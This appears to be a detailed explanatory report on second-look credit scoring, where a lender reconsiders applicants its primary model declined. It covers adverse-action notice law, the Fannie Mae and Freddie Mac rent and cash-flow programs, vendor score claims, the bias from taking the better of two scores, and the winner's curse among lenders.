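No court ruling, enforcement action or official statement appears to settle which model's reasons a lender must give when two scoring models both reject an applicant. The closest ruling is the Supreme Court's decision in *Safeco Insurance Company of America v. Burr* (2007), which addressed a similar question of causation. That case concerned insurance prices under FCRA, so it does not decide what an ECOA notice must contain.

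The insurer GEICO used Ajene Edo's credit score when it priced his car insurance. It sent him no adverse action notice because he would have paid the same with a "neutral" score, one calculated without his credit history. FCRA requires a notice when an adverse action is "based in whole or in part on" a consumer report. The Court held that this means the report must have been a necessary condition of the higher price. It therefore compared Edo's price with what GEICO would have charged him without considering his credit score. The two were the same, so GEICO owed him no notice.

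A lender could apply the same comparison to its second-look model. It would have refused the applicant even without that model, so the overdrafts would not count. But the Court chose its reading because it thought Congress wanted to prompt a challenge "only when the consumer would gain something if the challenge succeeded". That reason supports the applicant, because if the four overdrafts belonged to somebody else, a successful challenge would get her the loan.

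The Court acknowledged that its approach would leave some people unaware of errors in their credit reports. Someone whose true record was better than neutral could miss out on a lower price because of a mistake and never receive a notice. The Court considered this acceptable because the alternative would have sent notices to most new customers, who would soon have ignored them like junk mail. This worry hardly applies to twice-declined applicants, who are entitled to an explanation anyway. The only question is whether that explanation should include another line or two.

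Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, rejected the necessary-condition test. In his view, what a company actually did matters more than what it might have done, so an adverse action taken after reviewing a report is based on that report. By that reasoning, the overdrafts in a second look would be part of the basis for the refusal. This was a minority view, but it is closer to the ECOA commentary, which requires reasons that describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

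The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) took a similarly broad view of a narrower question, which was when lenders must disclose a credit score. Congress had just required them to disclose a score used in taking adverse action. The Board concluded that a lender must disclose a score it obtained unless the score "played no role" in the decision, and that even a minor role was enough. Some lenders wanted to tell applicants that they "may have used" a score, but the Board rejected this wording because it would probably confuse people.

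A second-look score that could have reversed the refusal clearly played some role. If it meets FCRA's definition of a credit score, the Board's reasoning suggests that the lender used it. But this would probably change little for the applicant. BankersOnline's *Multiple Scores* says that lenders that use more than one score need to disclose only one, and the lender could presumably choose the primary score. The applicant would then depend on the ECOA reasons to learn that her overdrafts had mattered.

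A lender might try to avoid the problem by separating the two decisions. It could refuse the applicant on the primary model, send her that model's reasons, and later run the opaque model on everyone it had refused, inviting only those who passed. The Board stated in 2003 that prescreened solicitations, which are offers to people a lender has selected in advance, are not applications under Regulation B. People who weren't invited would therefore arguably have made no second application for the lender to refuse. But this would be slow for anyone who needed a loan that week, and a regulator might treat the two steps as one decision if invitations routinely followed within days. If the lender instead asked refused applicants to apply again, it would have to give everyone it refused a second time reasons from the opaque model.

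## What have second-look programs achieved?

Companies that run or sell second-look programs have mostly published approval counts, and much less about how the borrowers repaid. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, have published the most detailed figures. In 2023 their programs helped a few thousand applicants by considering rent payments or bank-account records, so they tested new data more than opaque models. Firms that sell credit scores report larger gains, usually based on their own analysis. Much of that evidence comes from scoring whole groups of applicants, not just the people a lender has declined.

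### What a bank gains and gives up

FinRegLab points out that a bank that confines a new model to second looks can test it on a limited scale, but doesn't use its stronger model for most of its decisions. Some lenders use a "swapset" analysis to compare which applicants the old and new models would approve. A more accurate model will usually approve some people the old one would reject and reject others it would approve, but a second look can only add approvals.

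In the earlier invented example, the primary model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and the second look adds another 100. Suppose the second model would also reject 50 of the original 600 if the lender ran it on everyone, and that 20 of those 50 would default.

| | Primary model only | With a second look | Second model used for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 700 | 650 |
| Defaults | 30 | 45 | 25 |
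| Default rate | 5.0% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 230 | 145 | 175 |

Replacing the primary model would give the lender more borrowers and fewer defaults. The second look brings in even more borrowers, but it also adds 15 defaults, which the lender can't offset by refusing riskier applicants. However, replacement would take credit away from 30 people who would have repaid, and the lender would have to explain all its refusals using a model it may not understand.

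The more profitable choice depends on how much a default costs. The second look adds 85 good loans and 15 bad ones, so it makes money only if a default costs less than about 5.7 times the profit on a repaid loan. Replacing the model produces 30 fewer good loans and 20 fewer bad ones than the second look, so it is more profitable once a default costs more than 1.5 times that profit. If a default cost ten times the profit on a good loan, this second look would lose money, and the lender would have to raise the second cut-off or end the second look.

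The bank also usually doesn't use the second model to offer a lower rate. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that charges 6% on a mortgage to someone with a score of 760 and 6.7% to someone with 660. A second-look borrower might have a primary score of 590 but be no riskier, according to the second model, than a typical borrower at 660. If the lender sets the rate from the primary score, it charges the borrower for more risk than the second model estimates. That may be prudent while the second model is unproven, but it makes the loan less useful to the borrower.

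FinRegLab's discussion of second looks explains the trade-off but includes no results from any bank's program, so it does not show how large the gains and losses have been.

### Rent and bank records at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each run software that lenders use to check whether a mortgage meets the company's standards, but neither lends to homebuyers itself. The favourable result is "Approve/Eligible" from Fannie Mae and "Accept" from Freddie Mac, whose less favourable rating is "Caution". An applicant who doesn't get the favourable result might still find a mortgage elsewhere, so an improved recommendation doesn't necessarily mean an extra approval.

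Fannie Mae offers its rent feature to people who have rented for at least a year and who either have no mortgage on their credit report, have a limited credit history or have no credit score. If the software finds that rent records might improve an application's result, it notifies the lender. With the applicant's cooperation, the lender can then order a report covering twelve months of the applicant's bank transactions and resubmit the application. Freddie Mac also tells lenders when rent payments or positive cash flow may lead to an Accept.

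Fannie Mae started counting rent in September 2021, and Freddie Mac (2022) followed in July 2022. Both began assessing cash flow in applicants' bank accounts later in 2022. The results for 2023 come from Fannie Mae's *Equitable Housing Finance Plan Performance Report 2023* and Freddie Mac's *2023 Performance Report* (2024).

| Program in 2023 | Supplied bank data | Favourable result | Became loans the company bought |
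|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, rent | 146,455 | 2,244 | 596 |
| Fannie Mae, cash flow | 973 | 449 | 144 |
| Freddie Mac, rent | 1,171 | 224 | 51 |
| Freddie Mac, cash flow | 6,818 | 2,027 | 511 |

The figures in the "Supplied bank data" column are not comparable across programs. Lenders also order bank reports to verify savings, so Fannie Mae's 146,455 presumably includes many people who did not need their rent history to qualify.

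The rent figures have a fairly clear comparison, because the software can assess the same application with and without the rent record. In a presentation on Fannie Mae's program, Shifman counted applications as benefiting if they became approved and eligible because of rent history. Freddie Mac reports that its 224 applications would have received a Caution without it.

Freddie Mac's cash-flow results are harder to interpret. It lists 2,027 applications that received an Accept and 511 funded loans, but elsewhere in the same report it says "more than 500" moved from Caution to Accept. It may have counted only funded loans in the second figure, or perhaps most of the 2,027 applications would have received an Accept anyway. The program could therefore have changed anywhere from about 500 to about 2,000 recommendations.

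In all four programs, only about a quarter to a third of the favourable results became loans that the companies bought. Some applicants probably never completed a purchase, and some lenders may have kept the loan or sold it to someone else.

Missing bank data limited Freddie Mac's programs more than failed assessments did. In the rent program, lenders supplied the data for 1,171 applications, while nearly 16,000 others that might have benefited lacked it. About 19% of the applications with data received an Accept. At the same rate, the others would have produced about 3,000 more, but this estimate may be too high because people with good rent records may be more willing to share them. In the cash-flow program, more than 125,000 applications that might have benefited lacked the data.

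Fannie Mae's rent program has since grown. According to the *2025 Annual Housing Activities Report* (2026), more than 4,300 applications benefited in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2023. One likely reason is that the software can now also find rent payments on credit reports. In a Fannie Mae paper, *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*, Schwartz and Threadgill (2024) estimated that this would raise the share of applicants with usable rent data from about 2% to 4.1% among those with little or no credit history. The program is still small. Even if every application that benefited had led to a home purchase, those purchases would have made up only 0.6% of the roughly 704,000 that Fannie Mae supported in 2025.

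Fannie Mae also reports that more than 240,000 applications "used" cash-flow assessments in 2025. This figure can't be compared with the 449 favourable results in 2023, because an assessment can be used without changing the recommendation. The company had also widened the program, which originally assessed cash flow only where no borrower on an application had a credit score. Schwartz and Threadgill report that this was true of about 0.5% of recent applications. The software version they describe removed that limit, and about 7% of recent applications had enough bank data to qualify.

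The same update ended the separate risk assessment for the small group of people without credit scores, which had lasted about two years, and moved them into the main one.

Freddie Mac's *Equitable Housing Finance Plan* (2025) set modest goals for 2025, aiming to benefit at least 300 families through rent history and 625 through cash flow. These targets don't show how many families the programs actually helped that year.

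### Who benefited

Both companies say these features help them reach people whom conventional credit data serve badly. Fannie Mae's rent results fit that aim. Among applicants who gave their race or ethnicity, members of minority groups made up 52.5% of those who benefited in 2023, compared with 45.5% of all first-time buyers the software assessed. Black applicants made up 18.9% of those who benefited and 11.5% of the comparison group.

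Minority applicants, however, were underrepresented among those who benefited from Fannie Mae's cash-flow assessment. They accounted for 40.7% of all purchase applications, but only 32% of the people who supplied bank data for the assessment and 20.6% of those who benefited from it. Among applicants who supplied data, 309 of 562 white applicants (55%) received a favourable result, compared with 12 of 48 Black applicants (25%).

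These numbers are small, and Fannie Mae does not show how the groups differed in income, savings or debts, so the gap does not prove discrimination. It does show that a program meant to widen access can help some groups much more than others, even if it never makes anyone's result worse.

In Freddie Mac's cash-flow program, by contrast, half of the funded borrowers who reported their race or ethnicity belonged to minority groups, compared with 34% of all borrowers whose purchase loans the company bought that year. Fannie Mae's program covered different people because it was then assessing cash flow only for applicants without a credit score. The results of one program are therefore a poor guide to who will benefit from another.

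### What the mortgage data show about repayment

The approval figures do not show whether the extra borrowers kept up their payments. In its report for 2025, Fannie Mae breaks down defaults by borrowers' income and by the year it acquired the loan, but does not separate loans that benefited from rent history. It has also said it has no plans to tell investors when a borrower's assessment used rent history, so investors who share the risk on these loans cannot easily calculate a default rate.

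A default rate for the first few hundred loans would have been of limited use anyway. Among the loans to low- and moderate-income borrowers that Fannie Mae acquired in 2023, an average of 0.57% were at least 90 days late. At that rate, three or four of the 596 rent-history loans would be seriously late. If these borrowers were twice as risky, about seven would be, and chance could easily hide the difference. Fannie Mae would need to combine several years of loans to detect a difference, and the most useful comparison would be with loans that had only just qualified without rent history.

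Schwartz and Threadgill compared repayment on purchase mortgages that had a positive cash-flow assessment with repayment on mortgages from similar periods whose cash flow was unknown. Loans with exceptional cash-flow results performed "materially better", which suggests that bank records contain useful information about risk.

The cash-flow comparison is much weaker evidence about the people a second look approves. Fannie Mae had been receiving twelve-month bank reports since 2016 to verify income, employment and assets, so many of the borrowers in the comparison probably qualified on their ordinary credit records. A borrower with plenty of cash may be very safe if their credit record is strong, but still fairly risky if it is weak. For two other comparisons in the paper, Schwartz and Threadgill limited the loans to a narrow range of credit scores, down payments and debts. They do not describe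 doing so for cash flow, so some of the difference may come from those characteristics.

The mortgage programs also provide little evidence about opaque models. Fannie Mae publishes the risk factors that its software evaluates. The software reports to the lender whether it used rent history, and gives a reason if it received a bank report but did not use it. A lender can therefore identify which new information improved a result, even if it cannot see exactly how much weight that information received. This may not be possible when an approval depends on hundreds of interacting inputs.

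### Scores sold for second looks

FICO sells scores that lenders can use when the conventional score is missing or too low. All the results in this part come from vendors.

FICO Score XD uses data from outside traditional credit files to score people whose files are missing, outdated or too thin for the usual score. FICO developed it with the data companies LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Equifax and piloted it with 12 of the largest US credit card issuers. FICO describes it as a second opportunity to assess these applicants. Like Fannie Mae's original cash-flow assessment, it supplies information the lender lacked instead of overruling a low score. Still, a lender that used to refuse everyone without a score could use it only to add approvals.

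When FICO (2018) announced the second version of Score XD, it reported that the model could score more than 26.5 million previously unscorable files. A score does not guarantee approval, however, and FICO estimates in its marketing for Score XD that roughly a third of the people the model scores reach 620.

FICO reports that among people who scored above 620 on the new version and went on to obtain credit, 75% had a conventional score of 620 or higher over the following 24 months. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many defaulted, because someone can miss payments and stay above 620, or fall below it for other reasons, such as using most of their available credit. The figure also excludes people who did not obtain credit, and FICO gives no comparable figure for borrowers who started with a conventional score just above 620.

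LexisNexis Risk Solutions makes a stronger claim, that card issuers using Score XD can take on 45% more customers "while keeping bad rates constant". A bad rate is the share of accounts that end in serious trouble. Even if the claim is right, issuers would have more bad accounts in total. At a 5% bad rate, growing from 1,000 customers to 1,450 would raise the number of bad accounts from 50 to about 72.

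The other product, UltraFICO, adjusts a conventional score using records from bank accounts that the applicant agrees to share. FICO first released it in 2018, according to National Mortgage News' *FICO upgrades its cash-flow-powered score with real-time data*. In a product sheet, FICO (2025) recommends it for people near or below a lender's cut-off, so it suits a second look.

FICO tested the original version of UltraFICO on applicants with short or thin credit histories who had kept cash in their accounts, avoided negative balances and averaged at least $400 over three months. Of these, 78% got a higher score, and more than 40% gained over 20 points. FICO had picked people whose bank records looked good, so most of them could be expected to gain. The other 22% did not gain, and some of their scores fell. Because UltraFICO can lower a score, a lender that wanted to use it only for approvals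 would have to ignore any score that came back lower.

UltraFICO also comes with reason codes, short statements of the factors that most affected the score. A lender could use them to explain a refusal after the second look, so this product does not depend on the idea that approvals need no explanation.

A new version went on sale in May 2026. In its announcement, FICO (2026) claimed a 7% relative increase in approvals "with no incremental risk". According to an earlier fact sheet from FICO (2026), that figure applies only to people who have thin files or are new to credit, and compares the new score with an older one, FICO Score 8. A 7% relative increase means that a lender that had been approving 40 out of 100 such applicants would now approve about 43.

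These results come from FICO's analysis of the score, not from a lender's use of it on people it had declined. This affects the claim about risk, because a lender that uses a better score for everyone in a group can approve more people at the same level of risk partly by refusing some applicants who would have passed before.

### Studies of models used for everyone

The best independent evidence for machine learning in lending has the same limitation. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (FinRegLab, July 2025) compared several models' predictions with the outcomes of credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning model that used both credit bureau and cash-flow data predicted repayment best, overall and in every subgroup. At most risk thresholds, it also approved the largest share of applicants overall and in most subgroups, with relatively few false approvals. A machine-learning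 model that used only credit bureau data generally came second.

This is good evidence that a lender could benefit from replacing its conventional model. It also gives some support to second looks, since a model that ranks people better overall may well find good borrowers among those the old model declined. But it does not show how many of those borrowers would default.

In the invented example, a study of replacing the old model with the new one would find that the new model approved 50 more people and had five fewer defaults. Its overall default rate would be only 3.8%, even though the 100 people whom only the new model approved would default at a rate of 15%, because it would also reject risky borrowers whom the old model approved. A lender that used the new model only for second looks would still approve those risky borrowers, so it would keep all the old defaults and add the new ones.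 Before starting such a program, the lender would need the default rate for the newly approved group alone.

FinRegLab's study is also a limited guide to declined applicants because it tested the models on accounts that people had opened. Some of those people may have been refused elsewhere first, but a lender had eventually approved each of them. A bank's declined applicants also include people who could not get credit from anyone, and the study could not observe whether they would have repaid.

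## Why do errors gather among second-look approvals?

Second-look borrowers are likely to default more often than their second-look scores predict, even if the second model is as accurate as the primary one. The lender runs the second model only on people with low primary scores, and approves those whose second score is high. In some of these cases the primary model missed a strength, in others the second model missed a weakness, and the lender can't tell which.

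### The more favourable of two scores

A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every applicant has a true "quality", a measure of how reliably they would repay. Quality is normally distributed across applicants, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the two models produces a score equal to quality plus a random error. The two errors are independent, and each also has mean 0 and variance 1.

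An applicant scores 2 on the second model. A score that high usually reflects both real quality and lucky error. Quality and error vary equally, so the best estimate attributes half the score to each, and her expected quality is 1.

Now suppose the lender also knows that she scored −1 on the primary model. It has three equally reliable pieces of information: the average for all applicants, which is 0, and her two scores. The best estimate is their mean:

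expected quality = (0 + *s*₁ + *s*₂) / 3 = (0 − 1 + 2) / 3 = 1/3

Her second score has not changed, but two-thirds of her apparent quality has gone. The table repeats the calculation for other primary scores.

| Primary score | Expected quality, given a second-look score of 2 |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.00 |

If an applicant scores 2 on the second model, a primary score of 1 doesn't change the estimate of her quality, because 1 is the average primary score among such applicants. Any lower primary score is evidence that her second score is too high. If all the lender knows about her primary score is that it was below a cut-off of 0, her expected quality is about 0.44.

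Instead of requiring a second-look score of 2 from everyone, a lender could require a higher second score from people with lower primary scores. For an expected quality of 1, the two scores must add up to 3, so someone with −1 on the primary model would need 4 on the second. The lender would still be using the second model only to add approvals.

A lender that goes by the better of two scores for the same person faces a more general problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, because the highest estimate is likely to contain a favourable error. In one of their examples, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with variance 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With two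 options, it would average 0.56.

The effect shrinks if the second model is much more accurate. If its error variance is 0.1 instead of 1, a second score of 2 implies an expected quality of 1.82, and a primary score of −1 lowers this only to 1.58.

The effect disappears if the second model already uses everything in the primary score and gives it the right weight, because the low primary score then adds no new information. A cash-flow model that ignores past debts doesn't meet this condition. A model that includes them might still give them the wrong weight, since lenders have little repayment data on the people they declined.

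### Evidence from mortgages with two scores

The US mortgage market is a large test of what happens when lenders use the better of two scores. In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead of the older Classic FICO score. Lenders can choose either score for each loan.

*VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that by September 2026 this option was open to all approved lenders and the same upfront fees applied to both scores. A lender can therefore often get a borrower a lower fee by submitting the higher score. According to VantageScore's own figures, its share of newly securitized mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October.

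Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025), in *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, estimated the effect for the actuarial firm Milliman. They used about 45 million mortgages from 2013 to 2023 that had both scores, assumed lenders would always submit the higher one, and counted a loan as a default if it was ever 90 days late. Default rates within each score band were about 30% higher on average than under Classic FICO alone. In the band from 680 to 699, for example, 7.1% of loans defaulted when loans were grouped by either score alone, compared with 9.5% when they were grouped by the higher of the two.

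The total number of defaults did not change, because these were the same loans with new labels. But each label now covered riskier borrowers, so investors who priced the loans by score would charge too little.

The paper also breaks down the loans with a VantageScore between 680 and 699 whose Classic FICO score was lower.

| Classic FICO score | Loans with a VantageScore of 680–699 | Default rate |
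|---|---|---|
| 660–679 | 340,792 | 8.9% |
| 640–659 | 193,468 | 9.8% |
| Below 640 | 90,579 | 10.2% |
| Any | 2,610,349 | 7.1% |

As the calculation predicts, among people with similar VantageScores, those with lower FICO scores defaulted more often. Still, those with FICO scores below 640 defaulted considerably less often than the 13.6% rate among all borrowers with FICO scores that low. The higher VantageScores did identify safer people within this group, but they were riskier than their VantageScores alone would suggest.

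The figures probably understate the problem for a true second look, since they cover only loans that lenders approved when Classic FICO was the standard. Someone who got a mortgage with a FICO score of 630 may well have had other strengths, such as large savings, that many refused applicants lacked. The 30% estimate assumes that lenders always choose the higher score, which some may not do. The result does not depend on the unusual number of missed payments during the pandemic, because Glowacki and colleagues found much the same pattern without them. A later report, *Evaluating lender choice in mortgage credit risk* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez Magana, 2026), adds that other industry researchers have reproduced the finding.

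Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, which VantageScore hosts on its website, examines the roughly 1% of loans on which borrowers' FICO scores and VantageScores differed most. Borrowers in the larger of the two groups had a FICO score of at least 740 but a VantageScore below 660. They defaulted at a rate of 5.97%, compared with 2.81% for everyone with a FICO score that high, so the less favourable score was a useful sign of risk. The results were more ambiguous for borrowers with a low FICO score and a high VantageScore, whose situation is closer to a second look.

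The agency plans to fully adopt a third score, FICO 10T, by September 2028. This would give lenders another chance to find a score that is too high, although the bias should grow less than in Smith and Winkler's illustration because the scores draw on much of the same credit history.

### The effect on a portfolio

The effect on a lender's profits depends on how many defaulters the second model lets through. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and the primary model declines 4,000, of whom 3,000 would repay and 1,000 would default. The lender earns $300 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $3,000 on each default. Its break-even default rate is the profit on a good loan divided by the sum of that profit and the loss on a bad one:

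300 / (300 + 3,000) = 9.1%

Suppose two second-look models each approve 900 of the 3,000 good payers. The better one also approves 50 of the 1,000 defaulters. The other approves 150 of them, because its developers never trained it on declined applicants and it misses warning signs that are common in this group.

| | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved | 900 | 900 |
| Defaulters approved | 50 | 150 |
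| Default rate among approvals | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Profit or loss | $120,000 profit | $180,000 loss |
| Good payers still refused | 2,100 | 2,100 |

The better model is well below the break-even rate, and the weaker one is well above it. The weaker model's extra risk doesn't help any more good payers, since both models leave 2,100 of them without a loan. The weaker model approves more people in total, 1,050 against 950, so it would look more successful to anyone who saw only approval counts.

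Even the better model would look safer in a test on all 10,000 applicants than it is in the second look. Among the declined applicants, it approves 30% of good payers and 5% of defaulters. Suppose it would approve the same shares of the 6,000 people who passed the primary model, 5% of whom would default. In the test, 2.4% of the people it approved would then default, compared with 5.3% in the second look, because defaulters make up a much larger share of the declined group.

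### Applicants whom other lenders have refused

Applicants who fail one lender's test can try another, which creates a similar problem across the market. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse, and a lender can suffer it by approving someone its rivals turned down. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) analyses a market in which banks test applicants independently and imperfectly. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average creditworthiness of those who pass falls.

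In the same invented portfolio, the better second-look model leaves 2,100 good payers and 950 defaulters without a loan. Suppose they all apply to a rival lender whose model is equally accurate but makes independent errors, and those the rival refuses then apply to a third lender with another such model.

| Lender | Good payers approved | Defaulters approved | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 50 | 5.3% |
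| Second | 630 | 48 | 7.0% |
| Third | 441 | 45 | 9.3% |

The lenders' models are equally good, but the third lender loses money on these applicants because they have already failed more tests.

A shared test would remove the effect. Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, points out that if all banks receive the same signal about an applicant and respond to it in the same way, someone who fails at one bank will fail at all of them. In one of Shaffer's examples, 20 banks each use an independent test that is right 90% of the time. Their rate of loan losses is the same as if they all shared one test that was right only about 53% of the time.

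US consumer lenders get much of their information from the same credit bureaus, which helps protect each lender from approving bad borrowers whom the others decline. A lender that adds a second-look model with different data gives up part of this protection. The new data may reveal good borrowers whom other lenders miss, but the lender also becomes one of the few that might approve people who fail the standard test. It knows that its own primary model declined these applicants. It may not know how many other lenders did, although recent enquiries on a credit report give it some idea.

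Shaffer also looked for the effect in nearly half a million quarterly records of US banks from 1986 to 1995. New banks should suffer most, because everyone the existing banks have refused over several years can apply to them. In their third to sixth years, new banks wrote off loans at roughly double the rate of mature banks. Their write-offs were below average in the first year and about average in the second, presumably because loans take time to go bad. A new second-look program could also seem safer in its early months than it is.

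In a separate comparison of mature banks in 1990, each additional rival in the same metropolitan area was associated with a 0.1% relative increase in a bank's write-off rate. The increase per rival is tiny, but the areas had between 4 and 311 banks. The association was clear for commercial loans but not statistically significant for consumer loans. Shaffer suggests shared credit bureau data as one possible reason for this difference, which would fit the theory. Other explanations remain possible, such as looser lending standards where competition was stronger.

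More recently, Kick, Pausch and Ruprecht (2015), in *The Winner's Curse*, combined auction theory with evidence on German banks. They concluded that overoptimism leads banks to lend too much and later write off abnormal amounts. They studied whole banks, so their results are little help in estimating the size of the effect in a second-look program.

The strength of the effect can also change with the economy. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene explain that when banks screen more strictly in a downturn, each bank becomes more likely to see applicants whom other banks have refused. Banks respond by tightening their standards further. A second-look cut-off that worked in good times might therefore be too low in a recession, even if the model had not changed.

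Lenders can also pass riskier loans to whoever will fund them most cheaply. This is a form of adverse selection, in which whoever offers a deal attracts cases that are worse than they appear. In HousingWire's *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice*, the risk consultant Clifford Rossi analyzed 200,000 recent loans and found that lenders would send more of them to the Federal Housing Administration, the government's mortgage insurer, if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac raised their fees to cover the risk from lenders choosing the higher score. The agency's loss rate could then rise by nearly 14%. The analysis considered only prices, and practical differences between the programs would probably reduce the shift.

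### Applicants who learn what raises a score

Applicants may also learn which lenders and models are most likely to approve them. Shaffer expected that borrowers would discover, through several rounds of applications, which banks were most willing to take risks, and that the least creditworthy would eventually go straight to those banks. An opinion column in National Mortgage News warns of "score shopping" in mortgages, where a borrower with a FICO score of 720 might have a VantageScore anywhere from 660 to 800.

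Opacity gives a lender some protection, because applicants can't easily target factors that nobody can identify. But even without a full explanation of the model, a broker who submits hundreds of applications could compare the ones that succeed with the ones that fail and use the differences to advise later clients.

Some of the resulting changes would be good for everyone. An applicant who stops overdrawing her account probably has more money for repayments. If she instead moves a relative's savings into the account for three months, her balance rises but she is no more likely to repay. A model trained before applicants knew about it may reward both changes equally, because in the old data a high balance usually belonged to someone who had saved the money.

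Approve-only use makes gaming more attractive, since a declined applicant has nothing to lose from a low second score. If the lender asks for bank records, a person with two accounts could share only the better one. Someone whose records are all poor could decline to share them and be no worse off. The lender could limit this by requiring records from every account and restricting how often people can reapply, but both rules would discourage some honest applicants. It is unclear how common such gaming is in second-look lending.

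### When a second look still pays

None of this means that a second look must lose money. A better-informed model can add enough good borrowers to pay for its mistakes. It does so if the default rate among its approvals is below the break-even rate, which is equivalent to this condition:

(share of good payers approved) / (share of defaulters approved) > (defaulters / good payers) × (loss on a default / profit on a good loan)

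Both groups include only applicants the primary model declined. In the example, the right-hand side is (1,000 / 3,000) × 10, or about 3.3. The better model makes a profit because it approves good payers at six times the rate at which it approves defaulters, while the weaker model approves them at only twice the rate.

The condition also depends on the primary model. If half of the declined applicants would default, instead of a quarter, the required ratio would rise to 10 and even the better model would lose money. A second look therefore helps most when the primary model declines many people who would repay. A lender that improves its primary model may need to raise the second cut-off or drop the second look.

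Shaffer reaches a similar conclusion about competition between banks. Each additional bank raises the market's loss rate, but total profits can still rise if there are enough good borrowers and lending to them is profitable enough. Economists who study organisations have also defended the "or" rule. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared a "polyarchy", in which any one of several decision-makers can accept a project, with a hierarchy, in which every level must approve it. They judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible. But *Communication In Organizations* notes that the two systems lead to different types of error, so neither is always better. If a default costs a lender ten times what a good loan earns, the extra acceptances are profitable only if more than ten are repaid for each one that defaults.

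VantageScore makes a version of this defence for its own score in *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* (2026), where it replies to a later Milliman analysis that it says FICO commissioned. It argues that studies of past borrowers leave out millions of creditworthy people whom its score would newly identify. This is a fair objection to judging the score only by people who already got mortgages. But those studies also leave out the newly eligible people who would default, and the condition depends on both groups.

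The second score must also add useful information, and whether it does is disputed here. Mortgage Professional's *VantageScore mortgages are saving borrowers money, but some experts see higher risks* reports that researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, re-examined VantageScore's claim to predict default better than Classic FICO. After they corrected what they saw as problems in its method, most of the advantage disappeared. A score that isn't better overall could still be useful in a second look if it picked up applicants' strengths that the primary score missed.

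Even a profitable second look may have too low a cut-off. Suppose that, of the better model's 950 approvals, the 100 with the lowest second scores include 20 defaulters. The lender earns $24,000 from the 80 who repay and loses $60,000 on the 20 who default. If it raised the cut-off to exclude all 100, its profit would rise from $120,000 to $156,000, although it would refuse 80 more good payers. A lender that checks only the average default rate, 5.3%, would miss this, because the low default rate among its safest approvals brings down the average.

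## What can a lender learn from the loans it makes?

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the lender's past decisions determine which applicants have a "label", the outcome a model tries to predict. A second look eases the problem, because the lender now lends to some people it used to refuse and sees whether they repay. It still doesn't learn whether the applicants it declined twice would have repaid.

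### Four groups of applicants

Two models that can each approve or refuse divide applicants into four groups. The table shows these groups for the earlier invented example of 1,000 applicants, assuming the lender runs both models on everyone.

| | Second model would approve | Second model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Primary model approves** | 550 loans, 10 defaults | 50 loans, 20 defaults |
| **Primary model refuses** | 100 loans, 15 defaults | 300 refusals, repayment never observed |

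A lender with only the primary model sees repayment in the top row. With the second look, it also sees repayment in the bottom-left group. Before launch, the lender could have counted these 100 people with a swapset analysis, but it could not have known that 15 of them would default.

An ordinary second-look program doesn't run the second model on borrowers in the top row, so the lender sees 600 loans and 30 defaults there but doesn't know that 20 of the defaults came from only 50 borrowers. It could find out by scoring these borrowers silently, which means recording their second score without acting on it. In the example, the 50 borrowers whom the second model would have refused default at a rate of 40%, and the other 550 at under 2%, which would be good evidence for using the second model on everyone. If both groups had defaulted at 5%, the second model would have added nothing about people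 who pass the primary model, though it might still help with those who fail.

Silent scoring requires the second model's inputs, which the lender may not have. A cash-flow model needs bank records, and someone who has passed the primary model has little reason to share them. The records must also date from the time of the application. FinRegLab warns model developers about "leakage", where test data contain information that would not have been available at the time of the decision. Bank records from six months after the loan might show a borrower in trouble, which would make the second model seem more accurate than it is.

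Even among approved applicants, the lender learns whether someone repays only if they take the loan, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out. This could matter a lot for second looks, because most of the favourable results in Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's programs never became loans that the companies bought. If the safest second-look applicants tend to find better offers elsewhere, those who take the loan will be riskier than everyone approved on a second look.

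The lender can't count the 145 people in the bottom-right group who would have repaid. It has seen 655 people repay. From its loan records, it can tell only that it refused between 0% and 31% of good applicants. The share is 0% if all 300 twice-declined applicants would have defaulted, and 31% (300 of 955) if they would all have repaid. The lender also can't tell from these records whether the false denials fall more heavily on one racial or age group than on another.

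The range can be much wider for a real lender. LendingClub, an online lender, published data on both its loans and its refusals. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 390,644 applications from 2012 that were either refused or became loans with a usable outcome. LendingClub made 53,367 of these loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and refused the other 337,277 applications. If it had approved everybody, the default rate could in principle have been anywhere from 2% to 89%. Both extremes are implausible, but any narrower range requires an assumption about the people LendingClub refused.

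### What a stricter rule would have done

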